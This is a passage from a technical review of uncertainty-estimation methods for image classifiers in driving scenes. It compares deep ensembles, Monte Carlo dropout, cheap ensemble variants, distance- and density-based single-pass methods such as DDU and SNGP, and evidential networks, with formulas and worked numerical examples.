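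Kirsch also tested pretrained ImageNet models without further training. These models normally average information over the whole image before the final classification. He removed that step and treated predictions from separate image regions as ensemble members, up to 49 for the convolutional networks and up to 256 for a vision transformer. For the convolutional networks, rejecting images by the disagreement between these members improved accuracy on the remaining images more than rejecting by the original model's entropy did, but calibration was worse. He calls the results mixed and says they do not prove his explanation. A further difficulty with street scenes is that two regions may disagree simply because one contains a bus and the other a tree.

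### Whether a larger single network would do

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that an ensemble is better than any one of its members, but claim in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can provide the same benefits.

In their first experiment, the members of ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as expected. When the researchers compared only images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, the difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. The extra disagreement on shifted images thus reflected the greater uncertainty of the individual members, which can be measured with a single network.

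They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on shifted ones. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones.

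The last experiment tested whether ensembles withstand shift better than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on shifted images for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Single models lay close to a line, and ensembles lay along almost the same line. Ensembles also had no special advantage in calibration after accounting for their calibration on ordinary data.

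*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) adds theoretical support by studying random feature regressors, simplified models in which only the last layer learns. When each member has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, an ensemble quickly becomes almost equivalent to a single model with the same total number of parameters. The proof concerns prediction accuracy for these models and does not establish the same result for deep networks.

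The shifted images in Abe and colleagues' experiments all belonged to classes the networks had been trained on, so the results are better evidence about snow or a new city than about an object from an untrained class, such as a deer. They also acknowledge that finding a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, whereas ensembling reliably improves an existing model.

In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) compared two-member ensembles with larger single networks on ImageNet. The ensembles used computation more efficiently at the higher end of the range they tested, and their improvements on out-of-distribution data were more reliable. A cascade reduces computation further by running the second network only when the first one's uncertainty falls within a window around the threshold for accepting a prediction. If 30%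 of images fall within that window, the average is 1.3 network runs per image instead of 2. One such cascade accepted about as many predictions at a 5% error rate as a larger single network, with less than 30% of the arithmetic.

A car would gain less from this than the average suggests. It has to process every frame on time, including frames that need both networks, so its computer must have the capacity for the full ensemble, and the saving would be mainly in energy.

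### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which discourages reliance on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network several times. Each pass uses a different random selection of units, and the entropy formula applies to the outputs as it does to an ensemble's.

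Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters, and a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. However, it is slow because each image needs several passes through the network. Lafage and colleagues used ten passes per image in their driving tests, while their four-member ensembles needed four. Restricting dropout to the last layers is faster because the earlier layers have to run only once, but then only the last layers contribute to the variation in the predictions.

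All the variants use the same trained weights, so they explore one solution and its surroundings instead of separate basins. In their experiment with digits and letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout still gave near-certain predictions for some letters. Adding passes raised the entropy on letters much less than adding members to a deep ensemble. They also argue that the spread should not be read as Bayesian uncertainty when an engineer fixes the dropout rate in advance, because a Bayesian estimate must depend on the training data.

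### Cheaper ensembles

Other designs keep several members but let them share weights or computation. The table gives the approximate resources that four members need, as multiples of what one ordinary network needs. The shared-encoder row is based on an encoder that makes up 80% of the network.

| Design | What the members share | Parameters | Arithmetic per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | architecture and data | 4 | 4 |
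| BatchEnsemble | one full weight matrix per layer | just over 1 | 4 |
| MIMO | all layers except the first and last | just over 1 | just over 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles, half-width members | no weights | 1 | 1 |
| Sub-ensemble with shared encoder | the encoder | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Distillation | one network replaces all members | 1 | 1 |

*BatchEnsemble* (2020) gives every layer one weight matrix $W$ that all members share. Each member $m$ also has two short vectors, $r_m$ and $s_m$, and multiplies each entry of $W$ by the matching entry of $r_m s_m^\top$. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, and each member adds only 1,024 parameters. An ensemble of four members still needs close to as much arithmetic as four separate networks, but a graphics processor can do it in parallel as one batch.

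Each BatchEnsemble member can only rescale the rows and columns of a shared weight matrix, which limits how much the members can differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 the method behaved more like a single network than a true ensemble, while Monte Carlo dropout still showed some ensemble-like gains. Lafage and colleagues got more mixed results on MUAD, a data set of street scenes, where BatchEnsemble had the lowest segmentation accuracy of the seven methods compared but the best FPR95 for out-of-distribution detection.

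*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) describes MIMO (multi-input multi-output), which fits several subnetworks into one network. During training, the network receives several unrelated images at once and labels each at a separate output. Because one image contains no information about the label of another, the network learns largely separate internal paths. In use, it receives several copies of the same image and returns several predictions in one pass. The subnetworks reached distinct loss basins and often disagreed. However, they must divide the capacity of one network, and on MUAD, MIMO was slightly worse than a plain network at both segmentation and OOD detection.

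Packed-Ensembles keep the members' weights separate but make each member narrower. Halving the width of a layer's input and output leaves about a quarter of its weights, so four half-width networks together are about as large as one full network. They run side by side as a single network, but each member has less capacity. When Lafage and colleagues tested the method on MUAD, it achieved a little under half of the deep ensemble's gain in OOD detection AUROC with a quarter of the parameters. They suspect that the subnetworks were too small and suggest widening them, which would reduce the parameter saving.

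A sub-ensemble runs one shared encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, followed by several separately trained final sections. How much computation this saves depends on where the network splits. A late split adds little computation, but every member then receives the same features, so feature collapse in the encoder affects them all. The MIMO paper tested an extreme version in which only the outputs were separate, and found that the members were essentially equivalent.

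Distillation trains one new network, the student, to reproduce the output of an ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest it for devices with little memory. The car stores and runs only the student, but the developer still has to train the full ensemble first. A student that learns only the average output loses information about how much the members disagree, so its target would be (0.5, 0.5) for both the blurred figure and the deer. Training it to reproduce the spread of the outputs as well could preserve the distinction, but only if the members disagree on some of the training images.

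## Single-pass methods that measure distance or density in feature space

An ensemble needs several networks because it measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. A single-pass method compares the features of a new input with those of the training data. A classifier turns each image into a feature vector, often of a few hundred numbers, before its last layer. If training images of cars, cyclists and pedestrians form three groups in this feature space and the vector of a deer lies far from all of them, the distance is a sign that the input is unfamiliar, even if softmax confidence is high.

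The network computes the feature vector anyway, so the score adds little computation. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) timed five such methods on CIFAR-10 images in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. The methods took 0.35 to 0.55 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary softmax network and 5.17 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes.

### The Mahalanobis score

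Straight-line distance is a poor measure when features vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the covariance of the training features. For a feature vector $z$, the squared distance to the nearest class is

$$M(z) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Suppose that, within each class, two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A point 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while a point 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 16.

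Lee and colleagues proposed this score in 2018 for already trained networks. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, its competitive results depended on slightly altering each input, combining scores from several layers and tuning on held-out unfamiliar images. They suspect these steps were necessary because nothing in the training had kept unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. The tuning is a problem for a car, because its developers don't know in advance which unfamiliar objects it will encounter.

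### Feature collapse

A classifier's training loss rewards features that separate the training classes, so the network can discard other information without increasing the loss. For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first distinguishes cars from cyclists, and the second is 0 in all the training data. A network that keeps only the feature $z = x_1$ can classify the training data perfectly. But it maps the unfamiliar input (1, 5) to the same feature as the familiar input (1, 0), so any distance or density computed from $z$ is the same for both.

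Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. Postels and colleagues add that accidental correlations in the training data can make it worse, because a network that relies on them can ignore even more of the input.

Mukhoti and colleagues showed how much the features matter by training three networks on their set of clear and ambiguous digits, with images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy gave nearly the same AUROC for all three, between 0.83 and 0.84. A score based on the density of the training features varied far more, with an AUROC of 0.71 for LeNet (a small early convolutional network), 0.89 for VGG-16 (a plain stack of 16 layers) and 0.999 for a network trained with the constraints described below. Mukhoti and colleagues note that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have no densities in common, feature collapse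 cannot have occurred. Overlapping densities don't prove that it has, since they can overlap for other reasons.

### A bound on both sides

The usual remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. If $h$ is the part of the network that produces the features, the requirement for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$K_L\, d(x, x') \;\le\; d\bigl(h(x), h(x')\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x, x')$$

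with positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. Mathematicians call this a bi-Lipschitz constraint.

The lower bound prevents feature collapse. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 5 units apart but have identical features, which violates the bound for any positive $K_L$. With $K_L = 0.2$, their features would have to be at least 1 unit apart.

The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. With the feature $z = 100x_1$, for example, two inputs that differ only by 0.01 in $x_1$ are one unit apart in feature space, so sensor noise could make a familiar object look unfamiliar.

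An image network can't satisfy the lower bound for every input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which Postels and colleagues' networks reduced to 100 features. Any continuous mapping to fewer dimensions gives some different inputs the same features. The methods below therefore only encourage networks to satisfy the bound, and they work if the car doesn't need to distinguish the inputs that still have the same features.

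### Three ways to keep information in the features

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda \bigl(\lVert \nabla_x h(x) \rVert - 1\bigr)^2$$

The norm measures how quickly the features change with the input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A rate near 0 is a sign of collapse and a very high rate is a sign of excessive sensitivity, so the penalty pushes the rate towards 1. The penalty works with any architecture, but it slows training because the computer has to differentiate the gradients themselves. In Postels and colleagues' timings, a method designed around this penalty took 3.68 milliseconds per image to train, against 1.14 for an ordinary network. The penalty also constrains only the overall rate of change, so it is zero for the collapsed feature $z = x_1$, which has a rate of 1.

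Spectral normalisation limits the weights directly. The spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most by which multiplying by $W$ can stretch a vector. During training, whenever this exceeds a chosen limit $c$, the procedure rescales the matrix:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{c\,W}{\sigma(W)}$$

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which applies the technique to tissue images, describes it as mathematically equivalent to the two-sided bound. That claim is too strong, because the rescaling limits only how much distances can grow. A matrix of zeros would satisfy this limit, even though it maps every input to the same point.

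The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the next layer receives $x + g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, then

$$(1-L)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert x + g(x) - x' - g(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $L = 0.5$, one such layer keeps at least half the distance between any two inputs, but ten in sequence are guaranteed to keep only about a thousandth of it, since $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$. When $L$ is 1 or more, the left side is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing.

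In practice, researchers set looser limits than the proof requires. Mukhoti and colleagues used $c = 3$ for their digit networks, and Postels and colleagues found that values from 6 to 9 worked best for theirs, depending on the method and the data set. At these settings, the simple inequality does not prove that spectral normalisation preserves distances. Mukhoti and colleagues cite a separate analysis supporting that claim for convolutional residual networks, but the case for spectral normalisation depends on experiments. Postels and colleagues add that computing exact singular values for convolutional layers takes too much computation to be practical, and that the popular approximations may be suboptimal.

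Small design choices can lose information too. When a standard residual network shrinks the image, its shortcut connection uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues averaged the whole patch instead. They also used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small fraction of each negative value.

A third approach, reconstruction, avoids choosing a distance measure. MIR, an earlier method by Postels and others, trains a second small network, the decoder, to rebuild the input from the features, so the classifier must keep details that the labels alone would not require. This adds little to training time, at 1.34 milliseconds per image. However, reconstruction preserves only the kinds of variation that occur in the training data. In the two-number example, the decoder could always output $x_2 = 0$ without error, so (1, 5) would still collapse onto (1, 0). After training, MIR fits a mixture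 of Gaussian distributions to the features and treats a low likelihood as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

### DUQ: kernel distance to a class centroid

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax layer with one distance per class. It keeps a centroid $e_c$ for each class and computes

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c z - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z = h(x)$ is the feature vector, $W_c$ is a learned matrix for class $c$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. (In this simplified form, $\sigma$ absorbs a constant for the number of features.) The predicted class is the one with the largest $K_c$, and that largest value is also the confidence score. With $\sigma = 1$, the value is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

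Unlike softmax outputs, the values don't have to add up to 1, so a deer whose features lie far from the centroids of cars, cyclists and pedestrians can have a value near zero for all three.

Training pushes $K_c$ towards 1 for images of class $c$ and towards 0 for all others, while a gradient penalty discourages feature collapse. Each centroid is a running mean of its class's features, and this makes training unstable when there are many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not train DUQ on CIFAR-100, and neither could Postels and colleagues, who blame noisy centroids, since each of the 100 classes has only 600 images. DUQ also failed to converge when they trained it to segment driving scenes.

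### SNGP and DUE: a Gaussian-process output layer

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) keeps the softmax function but changes how the network computes the logits. A Gaussian process treats each logit as an unknown function whose values at nearby points are correlated. After training, it provides both a mean and a variance for the logit at any point. A common choice for the correlation between two feature vectors is

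$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - z' \rVert^2\right)$$

Suppose the process is trained on a single noise-free example and its variance was 1 before training. At a distance $d$ from that example, the variance after training is $1 - k^2$, which is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. The variance therefore returns to its original level far from the data.

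An exact calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which is impractical for a large data set. SNGP approximates it with random Fourier features, a vector of $D$ cosines with random frequencies and phases:

$$\varphi(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Az + b)$$

The entries of the matrix $A$ come from a normal distribution and those of $b$ are random angles, and both stay fixed during training. The product $\varphi(z)^\top \varphi(z')$ is then close to $k(z, z')$, so an ordinary linear layer on top of $\varphi$ behaves approximately like a Gaussian process. From input to score, the steps are:

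1. A residual network with spectral normalisation turns the image into features $z$.
2. The fixed random layer turns $z$ into $\varphi(z)$.
3. A learned weight vector $\beta_k$ for each class gives the mean logit $m_k = \varphi(z)^\top \beta_k$.
4. The variance is $v = \varphi(z)^\top S\, \varphi(z)$, where $S$ is an estimate, based on the training data, of how uncertain the weights $\beta_k$ still are.
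5. The network divides the logits by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$ and applies softmax.

Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the last step approximates drawing many random logits and averaging their softmax outputs. The division alone has a limited effect, reducing a logit of 3 to 2.5 when the variance is 1. Most of the loss of confidence far from the data must come from the mean logits, which shrink towards zero because $\varphi(z)$ is nearly orthogonal to the training vectors. They don't reach zero because a finite number of cosines never cancels exactly. With 1,000 cosines, the approximate correlation between two distant points typically differs from zero by about 0.03.

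Postels and colleagues take SNGP's uncertainty score from the size of the $K$ logits:

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{m_k}}$$

The score $u$ is 0.05 for the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example and 0.5 for three logits of zero, so it reacts to small logits as well as to an even split between classes. Mukhoti and colleagues object that SNGP cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because that would require the covariance between the logits of different classes, which SNGP does not model.

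Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) also combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process. It replaces the random cosines with inducing points, a small number of learned positions that stand in for the whole training set. Postels and colleagues used ten inducing points for CIFAR-10. DUE's uncertainty score is the entropy of the softmax output.

### DDU: a density fitted after training

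Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these special output layers are needed once the features are good enough. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. Afterwards, one pass over the training set gives the mean $\mu_c$, the covariance $\Sigma_c$ and the share $\pi_c$ of each class. The density at a feature vector $z$ is

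$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix, and it needs no unfamiliar images for tuning.

DDU first checks the density. If it is low, the input is unfamiliar and the softmax output should not be trusted. If it is high, softmax entropy indicates whether the input is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues set the density threshold so that 99% of the training examples fall above it, which implies a false-alarm rate of at least about 1% on familiar inputs.

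The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities in place of the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax because describing where the features lie and separating the classes accurately are different objectives, and they prove that a mixture with one Gaussian per class may be unable to achieve both. With a separate softmax layer, temperature scaling can also calibrate the class probabilities without changing the density.

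DDU needs many examples of each class because its density formula uses the inverse of the class's covariance matrix, which exists only if the class has more examples than there are features. This requirement probably affected the digit experiment described earlier, in which familiarity rose with the amount of training data. With 1% of the data, or about 120 images per class, the average log density of the test images was around −270 trillion. With 10%, it was about −1,279. The network, a ResNet-18, has 512 features in its standard form, so only the larger set had enough images per class. Part of the rise that Mukhoti and colleagues attribute to falling epistemic uncertainty may therefore come from better-conditioned covariance matrices. A driving data set could have the same problem with rare classes, such as people on horseback.

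### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, pedestrians and cyclists. The pedestrians' features are centred on (−2, 0) and the cyclists' on (2, 0). In both classes, the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The softmax layer gives pedestrian the logit $-2z_1$ and cyclist the logit $2z_1$, where $z_1$ is the first feature. The density threshold is 0.0008 because fewer than 1% of familiar inputs fall below it.

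| Input | Features | Density | Probability of cyclist | Softmax entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cyclist | (2, 0) | 0.080 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | familiar and clear |
| Blurred figure | (0, 0) | 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.693 | familiar but ambiguous |
| Deer | (5, 5) | 0.000000003 | above 0.9999 | below 0.001 | unfamiliar |

The deer has the most confident softmax output of the three, but its density is far below the threshold. The blurred figure lies 2 units from each centre, so each Gaussian has a density of $e^{-2}/2\pi$, or 0.022, there, and their average is also 0.022.

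DUQ would give the blurred figure, whose class is ambiguous, the same score as an unusual input whose class is clear. With $\sigma = 1$ and the features used as they are, the figure's largest kernel value is 0.14. A cyclist on an unusual bicycle, with features at (2, 2), is also 2 units from the nearest centre and gets the same value. Mukhoti and colleagues raise this objection to DUQ. DDU can distinguish the two inputs by their softmax entropy, which is 0.693 for the figure and 0.003 for the cyclist.

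The example works only because the deer has distinct features. If feature collapse placed it at (2, 0), its density and softmax output would match those of the clear cyclist. A network trained from different starting weights might have kept the deer separate, and an ensemble could use the disagreement between the two networks. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this a general limitation of single-pass methods, which do not represent the different solutions that training could have reached.

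### Whether the constraints do the work

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the role of the constraints by removing them. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Unlike VGG-16, the Wide-ResNet has residual connections. The first column and the ensembles of five use networks without spectral normalisation. The ensemble score is the total entropy.

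| Network | Softmax entropy | Density, no spectral normalisation | Density, spectral normalisation | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.858 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.977 |

Density in VGG-16's feature space did not beat the VGG-16 ensemble on this test or on two others that used different unfamiliar images. With the Wide-ResNet, density roughly matched the ensemble. Spectral normalisation made little difference in either network, so Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which support the lower bound, matter more than smoothness.

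This comparison does not isolate the effect of the residual connections, because the two networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy (93.6% for VGG-16 and 96.0% for the Wide-ResNet). VGG-16 was already much worse at detecting house numbers by softmax entropy. Without spectral normalisation, switching from entropy to density helped VGG-16 more (0.035) than the Wide-ResNet (0.016). The result shows only that density works better with a better network.

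On CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation left the AUROC of the Wide-ResNet's density at 0.875 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but raised it from 0.781 to 0.831 when they were everyday photographs. VGG-16's density did slightly worse than its softmax entropy on both sets of images.

Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation instead of switching it on or off. If preserving distance produces good uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should improve them, at least until it begins to harm classification. They trained networks on handwritten digits at many strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They measured error detection, although they call it calibration, using the relative area under the lift curve. This is 0 when the uncertainty score orders predictions randomly and 1 when it ranks every correct prediction above every wrong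 one.

The Spearman correlation between regularisation strength and this measure was 0.96 for MIR, 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. This coefficient compares only rank orders and runs from −1 to 1. The signs for SNGP and DDU are hard to interpret because both methods use spectral normalisation, where a smaller limit $c$ means stronger regularisation. Postels and colleagues mention this beside their plots but do not state whether they reversed the values before calculating the correlations. The results for MIR and DUQ are clearer because a larger setting means a stronger constraint in both methods. Error detection tended to improve with more reconstruction in MIR and to worsen with a stronger gradient penalty in DUQ.

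The experiment is a weak test of spectral normalisation, which provides no lower bound without residual connections. The networks had three fully connected hidden layers, and the paper's description mentions no residual connections. For DUQ, a penalty weight of zero gave the lowest loss on both the digits and CIFAR-10. That loss was measured on held-out familiar data, so the result alone does not show that the penalty is useless for estimating uncertainty.

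*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison by keeping one small convolutional architecture and adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection in steps. The networks learned five CIFAR-10 classes and were tested on house numbers as distant unfamiliar inputs and the other five classes as closer ones. For an ensemble of output layers that share the same features, the AUROC of disagreement on house numbers rose from 0.544 to 0.628. A score that uses the features without any labels did not benefit in the same way. On the five unseen classes it rose only from 0.456 to 0.505, which is chance level, and on house numbers it still ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the learned classes. The paper concludes that feature quality determines how well this label-free score works.

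*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses problems for which the correct epistemic uncertainty is known. For four methods that compute uncertainty from one network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation with the correct values by 0.10 to 0.11. This improvement may come from its effect on distances, or from its restraint of the weights, which ordinary regularisation also provides.

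### The trouble with pixel distance

Even a network that preserved input distances perfectly might not provide useful warnings. Spectral normalisation preserves the Euclidean distance between images' pixel values, and Postels and colleagues argue that this distance means little for images. They suggest this is why stronger regularisation did not reliably improve the results.

In a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, a cloud that darkens every pixel by 0.1 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10$. An animal on the road that changes each pixel in a 10 × 10 patch by 0.8 produces a distance of only $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8^2} = 8$. Pixel distance doesn't show which change matters for driving, so a useful feature space has to shrink the difference caused by the cloud and preserve the one caused by the animal.

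### Whether pretrained features are enough

Pretraining might produce such a feature space without any constraint on distances. In contrastive learning, for example, a network learns to recognise that two altered versions of an image, such as different crops or recolourings, come from the same original. This encourages features that distinguish individual images but ignore the alterations. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive training on very large data sets might make the features suitable for density estimation, but they chose spectral normalisation because such training is expensive.

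Postels and colleagues compared DDU with DCU, which also fits one Gaussian per class but relies on contrastive pretraining instead of spectral normalisation. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, DCU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.992 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.921, while DDU reached 0.663 and 0.638.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of pretraining. Postels and colleagues' version of DDU was unusually weak, since Mukhoti and colleagues' own DDU networks scored between 0.948 and 0.979 on house numbers. DCU also trained for longer and with more image alterations, and it classified 94.5% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88.4% for DDU. On STL-10, a third collection of photographs, DCU's AUROC was slightly lower than DDU's (0.725 against 0.737).

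Some recent work assumes that pretrained features do not collapse. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds a small output network to a pretrained vision transformer and applies spectral normalisation only to that network. This enforces the upper bound in the added network, but the lower bound depends on the assumption about the pretrained features. The assumption is plausible for objects like those in the pretraining images, but it needs to be tested on road scenes where, for example, a distant animal covers a few dozen pixels.

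## Evidential networks

Evidential networks are another kind of single-pass method. Their training loss teaches them to output a measure of uncertainty with each prediction.

### Evidence in place of softmax

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax function with one that never gives a negative output, such as ReLU. They treat the resulting numbers $e_1, \dots, e_K$ as amounts of evidence for the $K$ classes and calculate

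$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $u$ is the uncertainty, and the $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Researchers call this a second-order distribution because it assigns a density to every possible vector of class probabilities. If every $\alpha_k$ is 1, all such vectors are equally plausible. As evidence accumulates, the distribution concentrates around its mean $p$.

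The table shows three outputs for the classes pedestrian, cyclist and car, in that order.

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3/3 = 1 |
| (18, 0, 0) | (19, 1, 1) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 3/21 = 0.14 |
| (9, 9, 0) | (10, 10, 1) | (0.48, 0.48, 0.05) | 3/21 = 0.14 |

The uncertainty $u$ depends only on the total evidence, so it is the same for a clear pedestrian as for a figure whose evidence is split equally between pedestrian and cyclist, if the totals are equal. Only the probabilities show the conflict, but an even split can also result from having no evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A mixed review has the parameters (50, 50), and an unrelated sentence about deep learning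 has (1, 1). Both get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but $u$ is 0.02 for the review and 1 for the unrelated sentence.

A car would therefore need both numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes four cases by whether one class dominates and whether the prediction is certain. The case missing from the table is weak evidence for a single class. For example, evidence of (2, 0, 0) makes pedestrian the most likely class, with a probability of 0.6, but $u$ is also 0.6.

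### The loss and the penalty on misleading evidence

The training data contain only class labels, with no correct values for the evidence. For one labelled image, Sensoy and colleagues use the loss

$$L = \sum_k \left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as evidence grows. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessive evidence and less stable results.

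If the correct class is pedestrian, the loss is 0.02 for evidence of (18, 0, 0), 0.53 for (9, 9, 0), 0.83 for no evidence and 1.74 for (0, 18, 0). The loss is lower for no evidence than for strong evidence for the wrong class, but lower still for evidence split equally between the correct class and a wrong one. A network trained on this loss alone can therefore keep producing evidence for incorrect classes.

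Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty to discourage evidence for incorrect classes. They set the correct class's Dirichlet parameter to 1, which removes its evidence, and leave the others unchanged. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the resulting Dirichlet distribution and the one with no evidence. Its weight rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network does not settle too early on producing no evidence for images it might still learn to classify.

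The penalty is zero for (18, 0, 0), but for (9, 9, 0) it is 2.29, which raises the total loss to 2.82. At full weight, the penalty discourages the output that the table uses to represent conflict. Suppose half of all equally blurred figures are labelled pedestrian and half cyclist. At full weight, the average loss is lowest when the evidence is about 0.25 for each of these two classes, which gives a $u$ of 0.86. At a weight of 0.1, the best evidence is about 2.25 for each and $u$ is 0.40. Without the penalty, the evidence would grow without limit and $u$ would approach zero. The output for the same ambiguous figure can therefore indicate either conflict or a lack of evidence, depending on the penalty weight.

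Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on images from the other five. The evidential network's probabilities were more evenly spread on these images than those of Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble. This comparison used only unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would also have done well. But on familiar images, accuracy rose as the researchers rejected predictions with high $u$, so $u$ did contain information about errors.

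### Regression with four outputs

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extend the idea to continuous quantities, such as the distance to a truck. They assume that the measured value follows a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a second-order distribution over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. From these,

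$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The parameter $\nu$ works like a number of imaginary observations of the mean. The more there are, the lower the epistemic uncertainty.

Averaging over all values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution for the measured value $y$, and the main loss is the negative logarithm of its density at $y$. The classification penalty does not work for regression, because its divergence is undefined when the evidence is zero and because there is no finite list of wrong answers from which to remove evidence. Amini and colleagues instead add the penalty $\lambda\,|y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$, which is large when the error and the evidence are both large.

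On nine standard regression data sets, the method matched or beat five-member ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on likelihood. It took about a quarter to a third of the ensemble's running time, even though the ensemble members ran in parallel.

A good likelihood does not show that the network has separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty correctly. The Student-t distribution has a squared scale of $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$ and $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, so different values of $\beta$ and $\nu$ can produce exactly the same distribution. The table gives two examples with $\alpha = 3$.

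| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Squared scale | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty factor $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 |

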